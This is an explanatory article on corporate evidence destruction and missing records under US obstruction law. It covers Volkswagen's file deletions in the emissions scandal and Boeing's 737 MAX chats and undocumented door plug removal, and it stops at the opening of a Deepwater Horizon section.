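Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to destroying documents under section 1512(c), one of the two offences Congress created after the Enron affair. About forty employees had deleted thousands of files around the time the company admitted it had cheated on US emissions tests. The deletions began after an in-house lawyer told engineers that a litigation hold was coming.

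The fullest account is the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which VW signed in January 2017. The BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* reports that the statement draws heavily on an investigation by Jones Day, a law firm VW had hired. VW accepted the statement as true and promised not to contradict it. The statement identifies the managers and the lawyer only by letter, and none of them signed it, so it is an admission by the company and not a finding against any of them.

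VW's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the 2007 US limits on nitrogen oxides and still appealed to buyers. From 2006 they developed software that recognised the standard driving pattern of an official laboratory test. The software ran the car's pollution controls properly during tests but cut them back on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. US law calls such software a defeat device. VW sold about 585,000 cars with it in the United States, and its staff told regulators that the cars complied. In 2014 a study by West Virginia University found that two VW models polluted far more on the road than in tests. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then spent more than a year asking why, and VW staff gave them false technical explanations.

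### The document from July 2012

Parts began to fail in some of the cars in 2012. VW's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take. In July they explained this theory in separate meetings to Supervisor A, who ran engine development for the VW brand, and Supervisor E, who worked in quality management and product safety. The engineers brought a document that illustrated how the software worked, and each manager told them to destroy it.

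VW admitted that the managers gave these instructions, but not that anyone carried them out. The engineers then solved the technical problem by improving the defeat device. Cars would now start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Supervisor A approved the steering wheel function in April 2013.

The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* names Heinz-Jakob Neusser and Bernd Gottweis as the managers whom engineers briefed that month. It accuses both of encouraging further concealment but does not mention the document. A grand jury indicted both men over the wider fraud, but an indictment is only an accusation.

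VW's obstruction conviction seems to rest on the events of 2015 alone, because those are the only events that the statement of facts describes under the heading "Obstruction of Justice". Prosecutors would struggle to apply Section 1512(c) to the 2012 instructions. No regulator had yet asked about the discrepancy, so it would be hard to show that either manager had a particular proceeding in mind.

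Section 1519 would fit better, since it requires no proceeding. The EPA had to certify every model year before VW could sell the cars, and certification is a matter within its authority. A manager who had the document destroyed to keep the EPA from learning about the software could be guilty even though the EPA suspected nothing. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose. They would also have to prove that somebody destroyed the document, because section 1519 does not cover attempts.

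The document would have been strong evidence of what senior managers knew three years before the scandal broke. VW still described both meetings in its plea, presumably because attendees later told investigators what had happened.

### From the first disclosure to the EPA's notice

On 19 August 2015 a VW employee told CARB officials in El Monte, California, that some cars controlled emissions differently in tests than on the road. The employee was disobeying supervisors, who had approved a meeting script that concealed the software responsible. VW now had to prepare a formal admission, and its lawyers had to preserve the evidence.

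Lawyers at the US subsidiary, Volkswagen Group of America, drafted a litigation hold. Their contact at headquarters in Wolfsburg was Attorney A, the in-house lawyer who had been mainly responsible for advising on the US emissions problem since May.

| Date in 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 August | The US subsidiary's lawyers send Attorney A the text of their hold |
| 27 August | Attorney A meets engineers to discuss the software, tells them that a hold is imminent and says they should check their documents |
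| 28 August | The US subsidiary issues its hold |
| 31 August | Attorney A tells his staff that the German hold will go out the next day. At a meeting to prepare the admission, he again tells engineers that it is imminent and recommends that they check what documents they have |
| 1 September | VW issues the hold in Germany |
| 3 September | VW admits the defeat device to CARB and the EPA |
| 15 September | Attorney A advises 30 to 40 employees on what to do with new documents |
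| 18 September | The EPA publicly accuses VW of violating the Clean Air Act |

Several engineers at the meeting on 27 August took Attorney A to mean that they should delete documents before the hold arrived. After the meeting on 31 August, several people, including supervisors in the engine development department, deleted files about US emissions. Employees of Audi, a VW subsidiary, deleted files too.

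Around 1 September, when the hold took effect, several employees also discussed the copies of files held by "Company A", a Berlin engineering firm that was half owned by VW and had worked on the software. At least two VW employees asked people there to delete documents. The description fits IAV. According to *United States v. Volkswagen*, a U.S. Department of Justice page that tracks the criminal cases, prosecutors charged IAV in 2018 with conspiracy over the emissions fraud, but not with obstruction, and it agreed to pay $35 million.

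The episode hardest to explain innocently came two days after the hold. Supervisor A, who was among those required to preserve documents, asked the assistant of another manager, Supervisor D, to look in Supervisor D's office for a hard drive containing emails of VW supervisors, including Supervisor A's own. The assistant found the drive and gave it to Supervisor A, who later asked his own assistant to throw it away.

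At the large meeting on 15 September, an employee asked Attorney A what to do with new documents, since they could harm VW. Attorney A replied that staff should keep new data on USB drives and save only final versions on the company's system, and only if "necessary". The meeting took place two weeks after the hold, and the advice concerned files that staff had yet to create, although the BBC's summary describes the meeting as another occasion when he repeated the warning about the hold. A hold covers files on USB drives as well as those on servers, but an IT department cannot copy a drive it does not know about. Drafts kept that way would be easy to lose and hard for an investigator to find.

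The employees whose deletions VW admitted worked for the German parent company and Audi. A former employee of the US subsidiary alleged that deletions also took place in the United States. Fortune (2016) reported that he sued in March 2016, saying VW had fired him for trying to stop them. He dropped the case within months. The Truth About Cars' *Would-Be Volkswagen Whistleblower Suddenly Drops Lawsuit* (2016) quotes matching statements from his lawyer and VW that they had settled the matter "amicably". No court tested the allegation, and VW's plea does not include it.

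### How "check your documents" came to mean "delete them"

In the remarks that VW admitted, Attorney A never told anyone to delete anything. A lawyer preparing a hold needs to know what documents exist, and asking engineers to check is a normal first step. Thomas Potter, a litigation lawyer, concedes in Burr & Forman's *VW's $4.3BN Plea to Obstruction for Botched Litigation Hold* that the remark "perhaps could be well-meaning".

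VW's duty to preserve evidence had clearly begun by 26 August, when its lawyers were already circulating a draft of the hold. But an employee may easily assume that deleting is allowed until a hold takes effect, so by announcing it in advance, Attorney A gave the engineers what looked like a deadline. The criminal statutes do not mention holds, and an engineer who deleted files on 30 August was no safer legally than one who deleted them on 2 September.

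The warning also went to people involved in the concealment, as often happens in such cases, because a hold has to reach whoever has the relevant files. Supervisors A and D, who were both due to receive the hold, had approved the script for the 19 August meeting. VW admitted that the employees who deleted files wanted to protect themselves and the company, and their wish to protect the company was enough to make VW guilty as well.

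The message then spread by word of mouth. Employees who had never met Attorney A heard that a VW lawyer had recommended deleting documents about US emissions. By then the message was no longer ambiguous, much as Andersen's staff had taken reminders about a retention policy as an instruction to shred.

German investigators heard a similar account. In June 2016 Klaus Ziehe, a spokesman for the public prosecutor in Braunschweig, near VW's headquarters, said several employees had described a manager who encouraged them to destroy or remove documents. The manager gave no direct order, but "everyone understood", according to CarAdvice's *Volkswagen under investigation in Germany over deleted ‘dieselgate’ data*, which relays a *New York Times* interview.

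This is good evidence of what the engineers intended but weaker evidence of what Attorney A intended. He used nearly the same words on 27 and 31 August, which could mean he wanted the files gone or had not noticed how his listeners took the first remark. His advice about thumb drives is more damaging. Two weeks after the hold, an employee had told him openly that the new documents might hurt VW, and a lawyer concerned with preservation would have told the staff to keep everything.

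If the engineers acted corruptly, VW was guilty even if Attorney A had only wanted a list of files, because section 1512(c)(1) covers the people who destroy the records. In the Andersen trial, by contrast, the central question had been what one lawyer meant by an email.

The hold also made the nexus with an official proceeding easier to prove. Engineers who knew a hold was coming knew the company expected an investigation or a lawsuit. They also chose which files to delete based on what they believed the hold would cover, so they were picking out the evidence that investigators or litigants would need. Because VW pleaded guilty, no court examined this reasoning. The plea agreement does not identify the official proceeding.

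Potter advises companies to issue a hold everywhere at once and in writing, and never to tip off the recipients. He argues that a lawyer who knows enough to warn people about a hold should simply issue it. At VW, a single worldwide hold on 28 August would have made the second warning pointless but would have come a day too late to prevent the first. A written notice also depends on the honesty of the people who receive it, and it did not stop Supervisor A from getting rid of a hard drive. When the people with the files are also the likely suspects, the company would do better to have its IT staff copy the suspects' mailboxes and drives before it sends the notice.

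### The files that came back

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is stored. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. A large company also keeps backups, and an email stays in the mailbox of every recipient who did not delete it. VW recovered "large portions" of the deleted documents through "a variety of forensic means", according to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, which gives no further detail about the methods.

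VW itself told prosecutors about the deletions, partly through its outside lawyers. It investigated the deletions, reported its findings and handed over a large amount of other evidence. But it had not voluntarily disclosed the emissions fraud to prosecutors. The agreement lists both its disclosure of the deletions and its failure to disclose the fraud among the considerations behind the sentence.

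Some of the German data survived because employees had copied files to thumb drives before deleting them, according to Gardner Business Media's *VW Employees Were Encouraged to Destroy Diesel Data*. Fortune (2016) reported that they had returned some of the files. Ziehe expected the loss to be small. "We're currently assuming that we haven't suffered any relevant setbacks," he said in DW's *Did VW destroy evidence?* (2016), though he told other German media that a final judgment was not yet possible.

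If investigators recover a deleted file, the person who deleted it can be worse off than if they had left it alone. Investigators get the contents, often with a record of when the user deleted it, and learn which files the user thought dangerous. Failing to destroy the file is no defence, because section 1512(c) punishes attempts as severely as successful destruction.

VW has admitted to thousands of deleted documents and recovered "large portions" of them, but the plea gives no figure for those it failed to recover. The missing files may also differ from the recovered ones, because an employee who knew which message was most incriminating would have taken the most trouble to destroy it. Physical destruction is also harder to undo than deletion. If Supervisor A's assistant did throw away the hard drive, investigators could recover its emails only from copies elsewhere.

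### What the obstruction cost

The $4.3 billion that Potter's headline attaches to the obstruction plea covers the whole emissions affair, combining VW's $2.8 billion criminal fine with $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The obstruction count alone carried a maximum fine of $500,000. For the other two counts, conspiracy and importing cars with false statements, the maximum was twice the gain or loss if that was higher. The agreement gives no such alternative for obstruction, probably because nobody could calculate the loss from the deletions themselves.

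Obstruction had a much larger effect through the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow. The calculation for a company begins with a base fine, which for VW was $8,543,169,187. Prosecutors reached this figure by halving the loss they attributed to the fraud, to reflect the risk each side would have run at trial.

The guidelines then multiply the base fine according to a culpability score. Every organisation starts with 5 points. VW received 5 more because the offence took place in a unit with at least 5,000 employees and someone in its senior management had taken part in, condoned or wilfully ignored it. Obstruction added 3, while cooperating and accepting responsibility took off 2, for a total of 11.

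The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2013 Guidelines Manual* (2013) sets a minimum multiplier of 2 for a score of 10 or more and 1.6 for a score of 8. VW's plea used the 2016 edition and applied the same multiplier of 2 to the company's score of 11. Prosecutors then took about 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation and subtracted $11 billion for what VW had already agreed to pay to customers and into a fund to offset the pollution.

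| Step | With the 3 obstruction points | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability score | 11 | 8 |
| Minimum multiplier | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Bottom of the fine range | $17.09 billion | $13.67 billion |
| After a 20% discount | $13.67 billion | $10.94 billion |
| After the $11 billion credit | $2.67 billion | Nothing (about $65 million below zero) |

The actual $2.8 billion fine is slightly above the result in the middle column because the discount was a little over 19%. The three obstruction points raised the bottom of the range by about $3.42 billion, which is more than 6,800 times the maximum fine for the obstruction count.

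VW would very likely have paid a fine even if nobody had deleted anything, because prosecutors would hardly have accepted a guilty plea to a fraud of this size without one. The two sides negotiated the discount and the credit, and VW agreed not to contest the guidelines calculation but did not endorse it. The $3.42 billion is the increase in the starting point for the final settlement, and the effect on the settlement is unknown.

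The obstruction points also cancelled much of the benefit of cooperating. The multiplier stops rising at a score of 10, so VW's 2-point reduction, from 13 to 11, had no effect on it. Without the obstruction points, the same reduction would have lowered the score from 10 to 8 and the bottom of the range by a fifth. VW received an equivalent reduction only through the separate 20% discount, which prosecutors were free to refuse.

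Judge Sean Cox accepted the agreement in April 2017 and put VW on probation for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. To monitor the company's compliance, the government chose Larry Thompson, who had welcomed Andersen's conviction by a jury when he was deputy attorney general. VW had to tell prosecutors promptly about any evidence that its people were obstructing an investigation, including one that had not yet begun. The agreement also encouraged the monitor to report suspected obstruction to prosecutors without telling the company first.

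### Who answered for the deletions

The plea agreement protected VW and its subsidiaries, but not individuals, from further charges over the same conduct. Even so, as of early December 2026, no one is known to have been convicted for the deletions in either country.

The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, last updated in September 2023, lists nine people charged over the emissions fraud, from the engineer James Liang to the former chief executive Martin Winterkorn. Each was charged with some combination of conspiracy, wire fraud and violating the Clean Air Act, but none with obstruction. None of them worked as a lawyer for VW. A judge can increase a sentence for uncharged obstruction, so a deletion could still have counted against one of them at sentencing.

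In January 2017 FindLaw reported that Sue Reisinger of the *National Law Journal* had suggested Attorney A could be an unindicted co-conspirator, someone prosecutors consider part of a conspiracy but do not charge. Prosecutors have not publicly explained why they did not charge him. Most of the defendants lived in Germany, which does not extradite its own citizens to the United States, and prosecutors would have faced the same obstacle in a case against a German lawyer. They would also have had to persuade a jury that "check" meant "delete". The engineers who deleted files would have been easier to convict, but prosecutors may have needed them as witnesses.

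In Germany, the Braunschweig prosecutor began investigating one VW employee in 2016, suspected of suppressing documents and trying to shield others from prosecution. The Belgian broadcaster BRF, citing German media, reported that the employee had indirectly urged colleagues to delete data. Gardner Business Media reported that the suspect worked in VW's legal department, which fits Attorney A, but prosecutors withheld the name. No charge is known to have followed.

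German law also makes it difficult to punish the engineers. The offence of shielding someone from prosecution does not apply to a person who acts at least partly to avoid their own punishment, and VW admitted that its employees were protecting themselves as well as the company. Wanting to protect oneself is not a defence under the American statutes.

The largest German fine had a different basis, failures of supervision in the diesel affair. In 2018 Volkswagen accepted a fine of €1 billion from the Braunschweig prosecutor under the law on regulatory offences. Of this, €5 million was a penalty, the legal maximum, and the rest was to recover the company's profits.

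By the time of the plea, VW had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others. Those figures cover all the misconduct, including failures to supervise, so they do not show whether anyone was dismissed over deleted files.

The fifth criminal trial over the diesel affair opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, all former VW managers or employees, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* describes it as the last of the larger fraud trials.

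## Boeing: pilots' chats that survived, and work records that did not exist

Prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud over its 737 MAX airliner, but never with destroying records. Their best-known evidence was a set of instant messages from November 2016, in which the plane's chief technical pilot told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulator. Boeing gave the messages to prosecutors, but a jury acquitted the pilot in less than two hours. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that nobody had made a record of who last opened the panel.

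### Why pilot training depended on MCAS

To save fuel, Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model had. Their size and position made the nose pitch up in a tight, high-speed turn. Airline pilots do not fly that manoeuvre, but the plane had to handle it to be certified. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. As first designed, MCAS could act only in that turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, so MCAS could also act at speeds around takeoff and landing.

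Two groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had to approve the plane. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots of the older 737 would need. In its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that it had told the airworthiness staff, but not the Evaluation Group, about the extension.

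The group graded training from Level A to Level E. A pilot could complete Level B on a tablet in a few hours, while Level D required sessions in a full-flight simulator. Boeing had made Level B a design objective because airlines would save money on a plane that required so little pilot training. A simulator requirement could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

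Mark Forkner led the team that supplied the Evaluation Group with information. In December 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, colleagues would blame him for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". The group provisionally granted Level B in August 2016, and Forkner noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November he warned colleagues, about a different flight-control change, that telling the regulators of a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the decision.

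### The chat of 15 November 2016

Five days later, a 737 MAX simulator behaved unexpectedly while Forkner was flying it. That evening he messaged Patrik Gustavsson, a pilot on his team, from a hotel room where he said he had a bottle of vodka. He wrote that MCAS was "now active down to" Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant in the sim on me", at least according to a simulator engineer. Gustavsson answered that they would have to update a description of the system. "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," Forkner wrote. Gustavsson replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them.

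The Seattle Times obtained a longer version, which the Anchorage Daily News (2019) reprinted. In it, Forkner describes levelling off at about 4,000 feet while the plane adjusted its own trim "like craxy". He asks why they are only now hearing about the change, and Gustavsson blames the test pilots for keeping them "out of the loop". Forkner emailed himself a copy shortly before three the next morning. If Boeing's chat system had erased messages automatically, as Google's later did, that email might have been the only record of the conversation.

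The chat can be read as a confession that Forkner had just realised he had misinformed the FAA. In June 2015, he and other Boeing staff had told the Evaluation Group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn. His lawyer, David Gerger, read the chat as a complaint about a faulty simulator, and said Forkner believed that the plane was safe and that somebody would fix the simulator.

Boeing's explanation only partly supported Gerger. In a statement printed in AINonline's *Boeing Blasts Release of Messages about Max Sim Session* (2019), the company said the simulator software was still being tested that day, but that it, too, "provided for MCAS operation at low speed". A glitch could therefore have caused what Forkner saw, and he could still have correctly concluded that Boeing had extended MCAS.

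The word "unknowingly" describes an innocent mistake, so any crime had to be something he did after he knew better. His legal position therefore depended on what he believed in the weeks that followed. On 22 November he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the FAA's draft report on the plane because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July with Level B training and no mention of MCAS. The manuals that US airlines gave their pilots also left it out.

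### Who received the chat, and when

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. A single faulty sensor triggered MCAS on each flight. Boeing found the chat between the two crashes, according to Johnsson and Levin's *Boeing CEO Confronted on ‘Stunning’ Pilot Messages*, but the messages reached different parts of the government months apart.

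| Date | Who received the chat |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | The Justice Department, which had opened a criminal investigation |
| 17 October 2019 | The chief lawyer of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department |
| 18 October 2019 | The public, through a Reuters report; Boeing tells the House transportation committee about the chat the same day |

The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, demanded an explanation "immediately", according to DW's *Boeing withheld worrying messages on 737 MAX* (2019). When Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing on the crashes in March 2019, he did not know that prosecutors already had the messages, and he later said so angrily, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Senator Cruz Stunned that Boeing CEO Says He Didn’t Read 2016 Pilot Chats*. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified that he knew about the messages before the second crash but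 not what they said, and that he had left it to the company's lawyers to give them to the right authorities. He apologised to Dickson.

A person familiar with the matter told the Seattle Times that Boeing had withheld the chat from the FAA because the criminal investigation presumably concerned Boeing's dealings with that agency. The company had also spent months trying to get Forkner or his lawyer to explain the messages. The explanation for withholding the chat is plausible, since a company under investigation has reason not to discuss evidence with likely witnesses, but it did little to restore trust. When more messages surfaced that December, Boeing told the FAA that they existed but did not at first hand them over or describe them, according to Fortune (2019).

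Section 1519 covers concealing a record from a regulator as well as destroying it, but prosecutors did not charge Boeing under it for concealment. They would have struggled to show that Boeing meant to obstruct a federal matter by withholding from one agency a document it had already given to the Justice Department.

The delay probably did not keep the FAA from understanding MCAS itself, because the Evaluation Group had learned about the low-speed version after the Lion Air crash. But while the agency was working with Boeing on changes to the software, it lacked evidence of how long Boeing's pilots had known. Boeing later admitted that the second pilot in the chat had told an FAA official after that crash that he had been unaware of the wider range. It also admitted that he had caused the company to give the FAA a misleading presentation. The pilot himself did not make these admissions, and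 prosecutors never charged him.

### The 2021 agreement with Boeing

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States under section 371 of title 18, which covers agreements to obstruct a government function by dishonest means. They deferred the prosecution for three years under an agreement with Boeing. A conspiracy needs at least two people, and the chat was between two Boeing pilots. In its statement of facts, Boeing said the conspiracy began in November 2016. It accepted that the pilots had acted within the scope of their jobs and partly to benefit the company, which was enough to make Boeing guilty too.

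Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to compensate airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had calculated it would save by avoiding simulator training. That was the lowest fine in the sentencing guidelines range.

Prosecutors added no points to Boeing's culpability score for obstruction, although they recorded that its response had "frustrated" the first six months of their investigation. Volkswagen received three extra points for its deletions. The same increase would have raised Boeing's score from 5 to 8 and the bottom of its fine range from $243.6 million to about $390 million. Prosecutors gave Boeing less credit because it cooperated slowly, but it still received the full two-point reduction for cooperating and accepting responsibility.

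The Justice Department also concluded that senior management had not facilitated the deception and that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. One reason was that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change.

The chat was probably decisive for this settlement. Forkner's requests to delete MCAS from the FAA's report would look innocent if he still believed the old description of the software. The messages showed prosecutors when two employees apparently stopped believing it. Without the messages, the government would have had to rely on a senior engineer's memory of a phone call.

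Evidence other than the chat showed investigators how the plane had failed and that the FAA had been poorly informed. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019, seven months before the messages became public, that the FAA was not fully aware of the extension to low speeds. Forkner's messages bear on only part of the account in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote it, blamed the crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and weak oversight by the FAA.

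### The trial of Mark Forkner

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on six counts. Four were for wire fraud, on the theory that he had deceived Boeing's airline customers by hiding from them what he had kept from the FAA. The court dismissed the other two, which alleged fraud involving aircraft parts, in February 2022. According to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), by his lawyers at Gerger Hennessy Martin, the judge held that MCAS was not a "part" under the statute. Boeing had admitted the opposite in its settlement a year earlier. A company that wants to settle has little reason to dispute a definition, but Forkner had good reason to, because a third of his charges depended on it.

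The trial opened in Fort Worth in March 2022. The government's evidence that Forkner knew about the change consisted of the chat and the telephone call. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner called him some time after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he confirmed it did. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, told jurors that Forkner never passed this on and kept assuring her that pilots would never encounter MCAS. She said "He lied," according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*.

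Gerger challenged the evidence of the call because no email, text or memo recorded it. He also had documents showing that Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's group a technical description of MCAS that nobody had updated after the change. The only defence witness, Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported a simulator malfunction that day. St. Germain had reproduced the problem and had it fixed. He said MCAS could not have activated in the conditions Forkner was simulating.

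Jurors acquitted Forkner on all four counts on 23 March. Most reports put their deliberations at under two hours, but Courthouse News put them at under one. One juror called the affair a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", Godlewski reports in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

The verdict means that the government failed to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. It does not establish that the chat was only about a simulator. The messages left room for doubt. They are good evidence of what Forkner thought on one evening, but they contain no plan to mislead anyone, and Gustavsson's first reaction was that he and Forkner would have to update a document. To convict, jurors had to believe that Forkner still thought MCAS had changed when he wrote to the FAA a week later, and that he kept quiet to deceive. St. Germain's evidence gave them another explanation,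 in which Forkner reported a fault, somebody fixed it, and he went back to the description in his files.

The same chat did more damage to Boeing than to Forkner, its chief technical pilot, because nobody tested it in court in the company's case. Boeing had agreed to a statement of facts about what its two pilots knew and intended, and had promised not to contradict it. It remained bound by its admission that Forkner had knowingly conspired to defraud the FAA, even after a jury acquitted him of fraud over the same events. The offences were different, so the two outcomes do not formally conflict. Still, the admission is weak evidence against Forkner, because he had no part in negotiating it.

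Messages like Forkner's also support the argument that keeping everything makes staff less candid. At his trial, though, Forkner benefited from the lack of an email from Loffing confirming the change. Even a two-line one would have been far more damaging to him than anything he wrote from the hotel.

### From the breach finding to the dismissal

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement was due to end, the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane. On 14 May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors could now revive the original charge.

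Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to the conspiracy count and serve probation. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December because its terms were not in the public interest, according to the later dismissal order published by the Justice Department. In May 2025 prosecutors instead signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge in return for payments and reforms. The Fifth Circuit put the sum at $1.1 billion in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing would pay a fine, add to the victims' compensation fund and invest in safety, with no independent monitor, according to The Seattle Times (2026).

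The government argued that a trial might end with a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment (Fortune, 2025). Forkner's acquittal makes that fear understandable. But Boeing had promised in 2021 that if prosecutors revived the charge, it would not dispute the statement of facts, and that jurors could hear it as evidence. Prosecutors would have started a trial of the company with admissions they never had against Forkner, although Boeing might have contested whether it had breached the agreement.

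O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers, but he held that he had no authority to refuse it. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the judge had accepted many of the families' factual objections but found no legal basis for acting on them.

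The families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, and lost on 31 March 2026. The judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement and that the act gave the court no power to review the dismissal. They treated the challenge to the 2021 agreement as moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. A court had ruled in 2023 that the Justice Department violated the families' rights by negotiating the 2021 agreement without consulting them.

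The families then asked the full court to rehear the case, as *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reported in April. The court had refused by 26 May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). Boeing therefore has no conviction over the 737 MAX, although prosecutors can refile the charge if the company breaks the new agreement.

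### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) tore off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 14,830 feet as the plane climbed after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to stop the panel from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs how that happened.

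In September 2023 Boeing staff at the Renton factory in Washington State opened the plug so that workers from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required whoever disturbed a finished part to create a removal record, but nobody did. The record would have cancelled the earlier inspection approval, listed the steps for putting the part back and required new signatures, including an inspector's. Somebody closed the plug the next evening without the bolts, and no document required a check. The inspector who signed off the related job on 20 September confirmed that the rivet steps had signatures but did not look at the plane. Workers had already covered the plug with interior panels.

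Investigators worked out the timing from informal records, such as timecards, badge logs, text messages and a tracking tool in which staff asked one another for help. On 17 September someone entered a reminder in the tool that if the job needed a removal, "a removal needs to [be] written first". At seven the next morning, someone wrote there that a mechanic was opening the door. At about 18:39 on 19 September, an employee texted a colleague a photograph while discussing refitting the interior. The photograph showed the plug closed, with no hardware at the three visible bolt positions.

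The photograph did not show who had closed the plug, and nobody who gave a statement or an interview admitted knowing who had opened or closed it. The only door worker with real experience of the task was on leave both days. The door manager did not recall asking anyone to open the plug. A team lead told investigators he felt vulnerable to retaliation as Boeing searched for the people involved, so staff may have had reasons to say little.

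Boeing had no record to consult, so it guessed who had closed the plug. At a media briefing in June 2024, its head of quality said "we know the move crew closed the plug", meaning the workers who prepare planes to leave the factory. The NTSB had not authorised the disclosure and stopped sharing information from the investigation with the company. At a hearing that August, the same executive agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed the plug.

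### A destroyed record and a record nobody made

The NTSB concluded that whoever opened the plug never generated a removal record. A search found none, and the software's job history also points to that conclusion. Boeing's production software would have linked a removal record to the job that had revealed the bad rivets, and that job should then have stayed open until an inspector approved the refitted plug. Instead, the inspector was able to close the job, and nobody inspected the plug. If someone had made a record and deleted it later, the trail would not have matched these events.

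Obstruction law mostly does not cover records that never existed. Section 1519 does not punish failing to write something down, and the civil rule on lost electronic evidence applies only to information that a party once had. Forensic recovery, which brought back many of Volkswagen's files, cannot help either. Any penalty has to come from a rule that required the record. Boeing had such a rule in its own removal instruction, and FAA regulations require manufacturers to maintain a quality system that controls inspections and quality records. A person who leaves something unrecorded to deceive a regulator might still commit fraud, but prosecutors would have to prove that purpose without the document.

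The NTSB found much evidence pointing to confusion instead. The removal instruction ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times in ten years, and it had come up in 16 compliance matters with the FAA between 2018 and 2023, some involving missing removal records. But without a removal record, investigators never learned who opened the plug, so they could not determine whether that person understood the requirement.

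A search of Boeing's production system found 62 earlier occasions, on 28 planes, when staff had opened or removed such a plug, all with the proper paperwork. The search could find only documented openings, so it could not show how often staff had skipped the paperwork. An undocumented opening would have gone unnoticed unless the plane had an accident, as this one did.

Other evidence was missing because recordings had been deleted or overwritten. Boeing kept its factory security video for 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after workers closed the plug. By then the video had been routinely deleted, at a time when nobody expected an investigation. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound and recorded over the flight. The NTSB counted more than 20 investigations since 2018 affected by similar losses, and Congress has since required recorders that hold 25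 hours.

A Spirit contractor also signed a false record on 6 September, stating that the rivets had been replaced. A Boeing inspector found them "just painted over". Spirit said the mechanic had confused the plane with another. A knowingly false entry made to mislead the FAA would clearly fall under section 1519, but an honest mix-up would not. Because the entry existed, the inspector could read and challenge it, which he did the same day.

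After the accident, Boeing simplified the instruction and retrained staff. It also began work with Spirit on a new design in which the interior panels will not fit unless extra retaining devices are engaged, and removed bolts hang from cords in plain view. Workers could then see that a plug was unsecured even if nobody had filled in the form.

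## Deepwater Horizon: deleted simulations and deleted text messages

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers and starting the largest offshore oil spill in US history. BP, which owned most of the well, and its contractors then disputed for years who was to blame.

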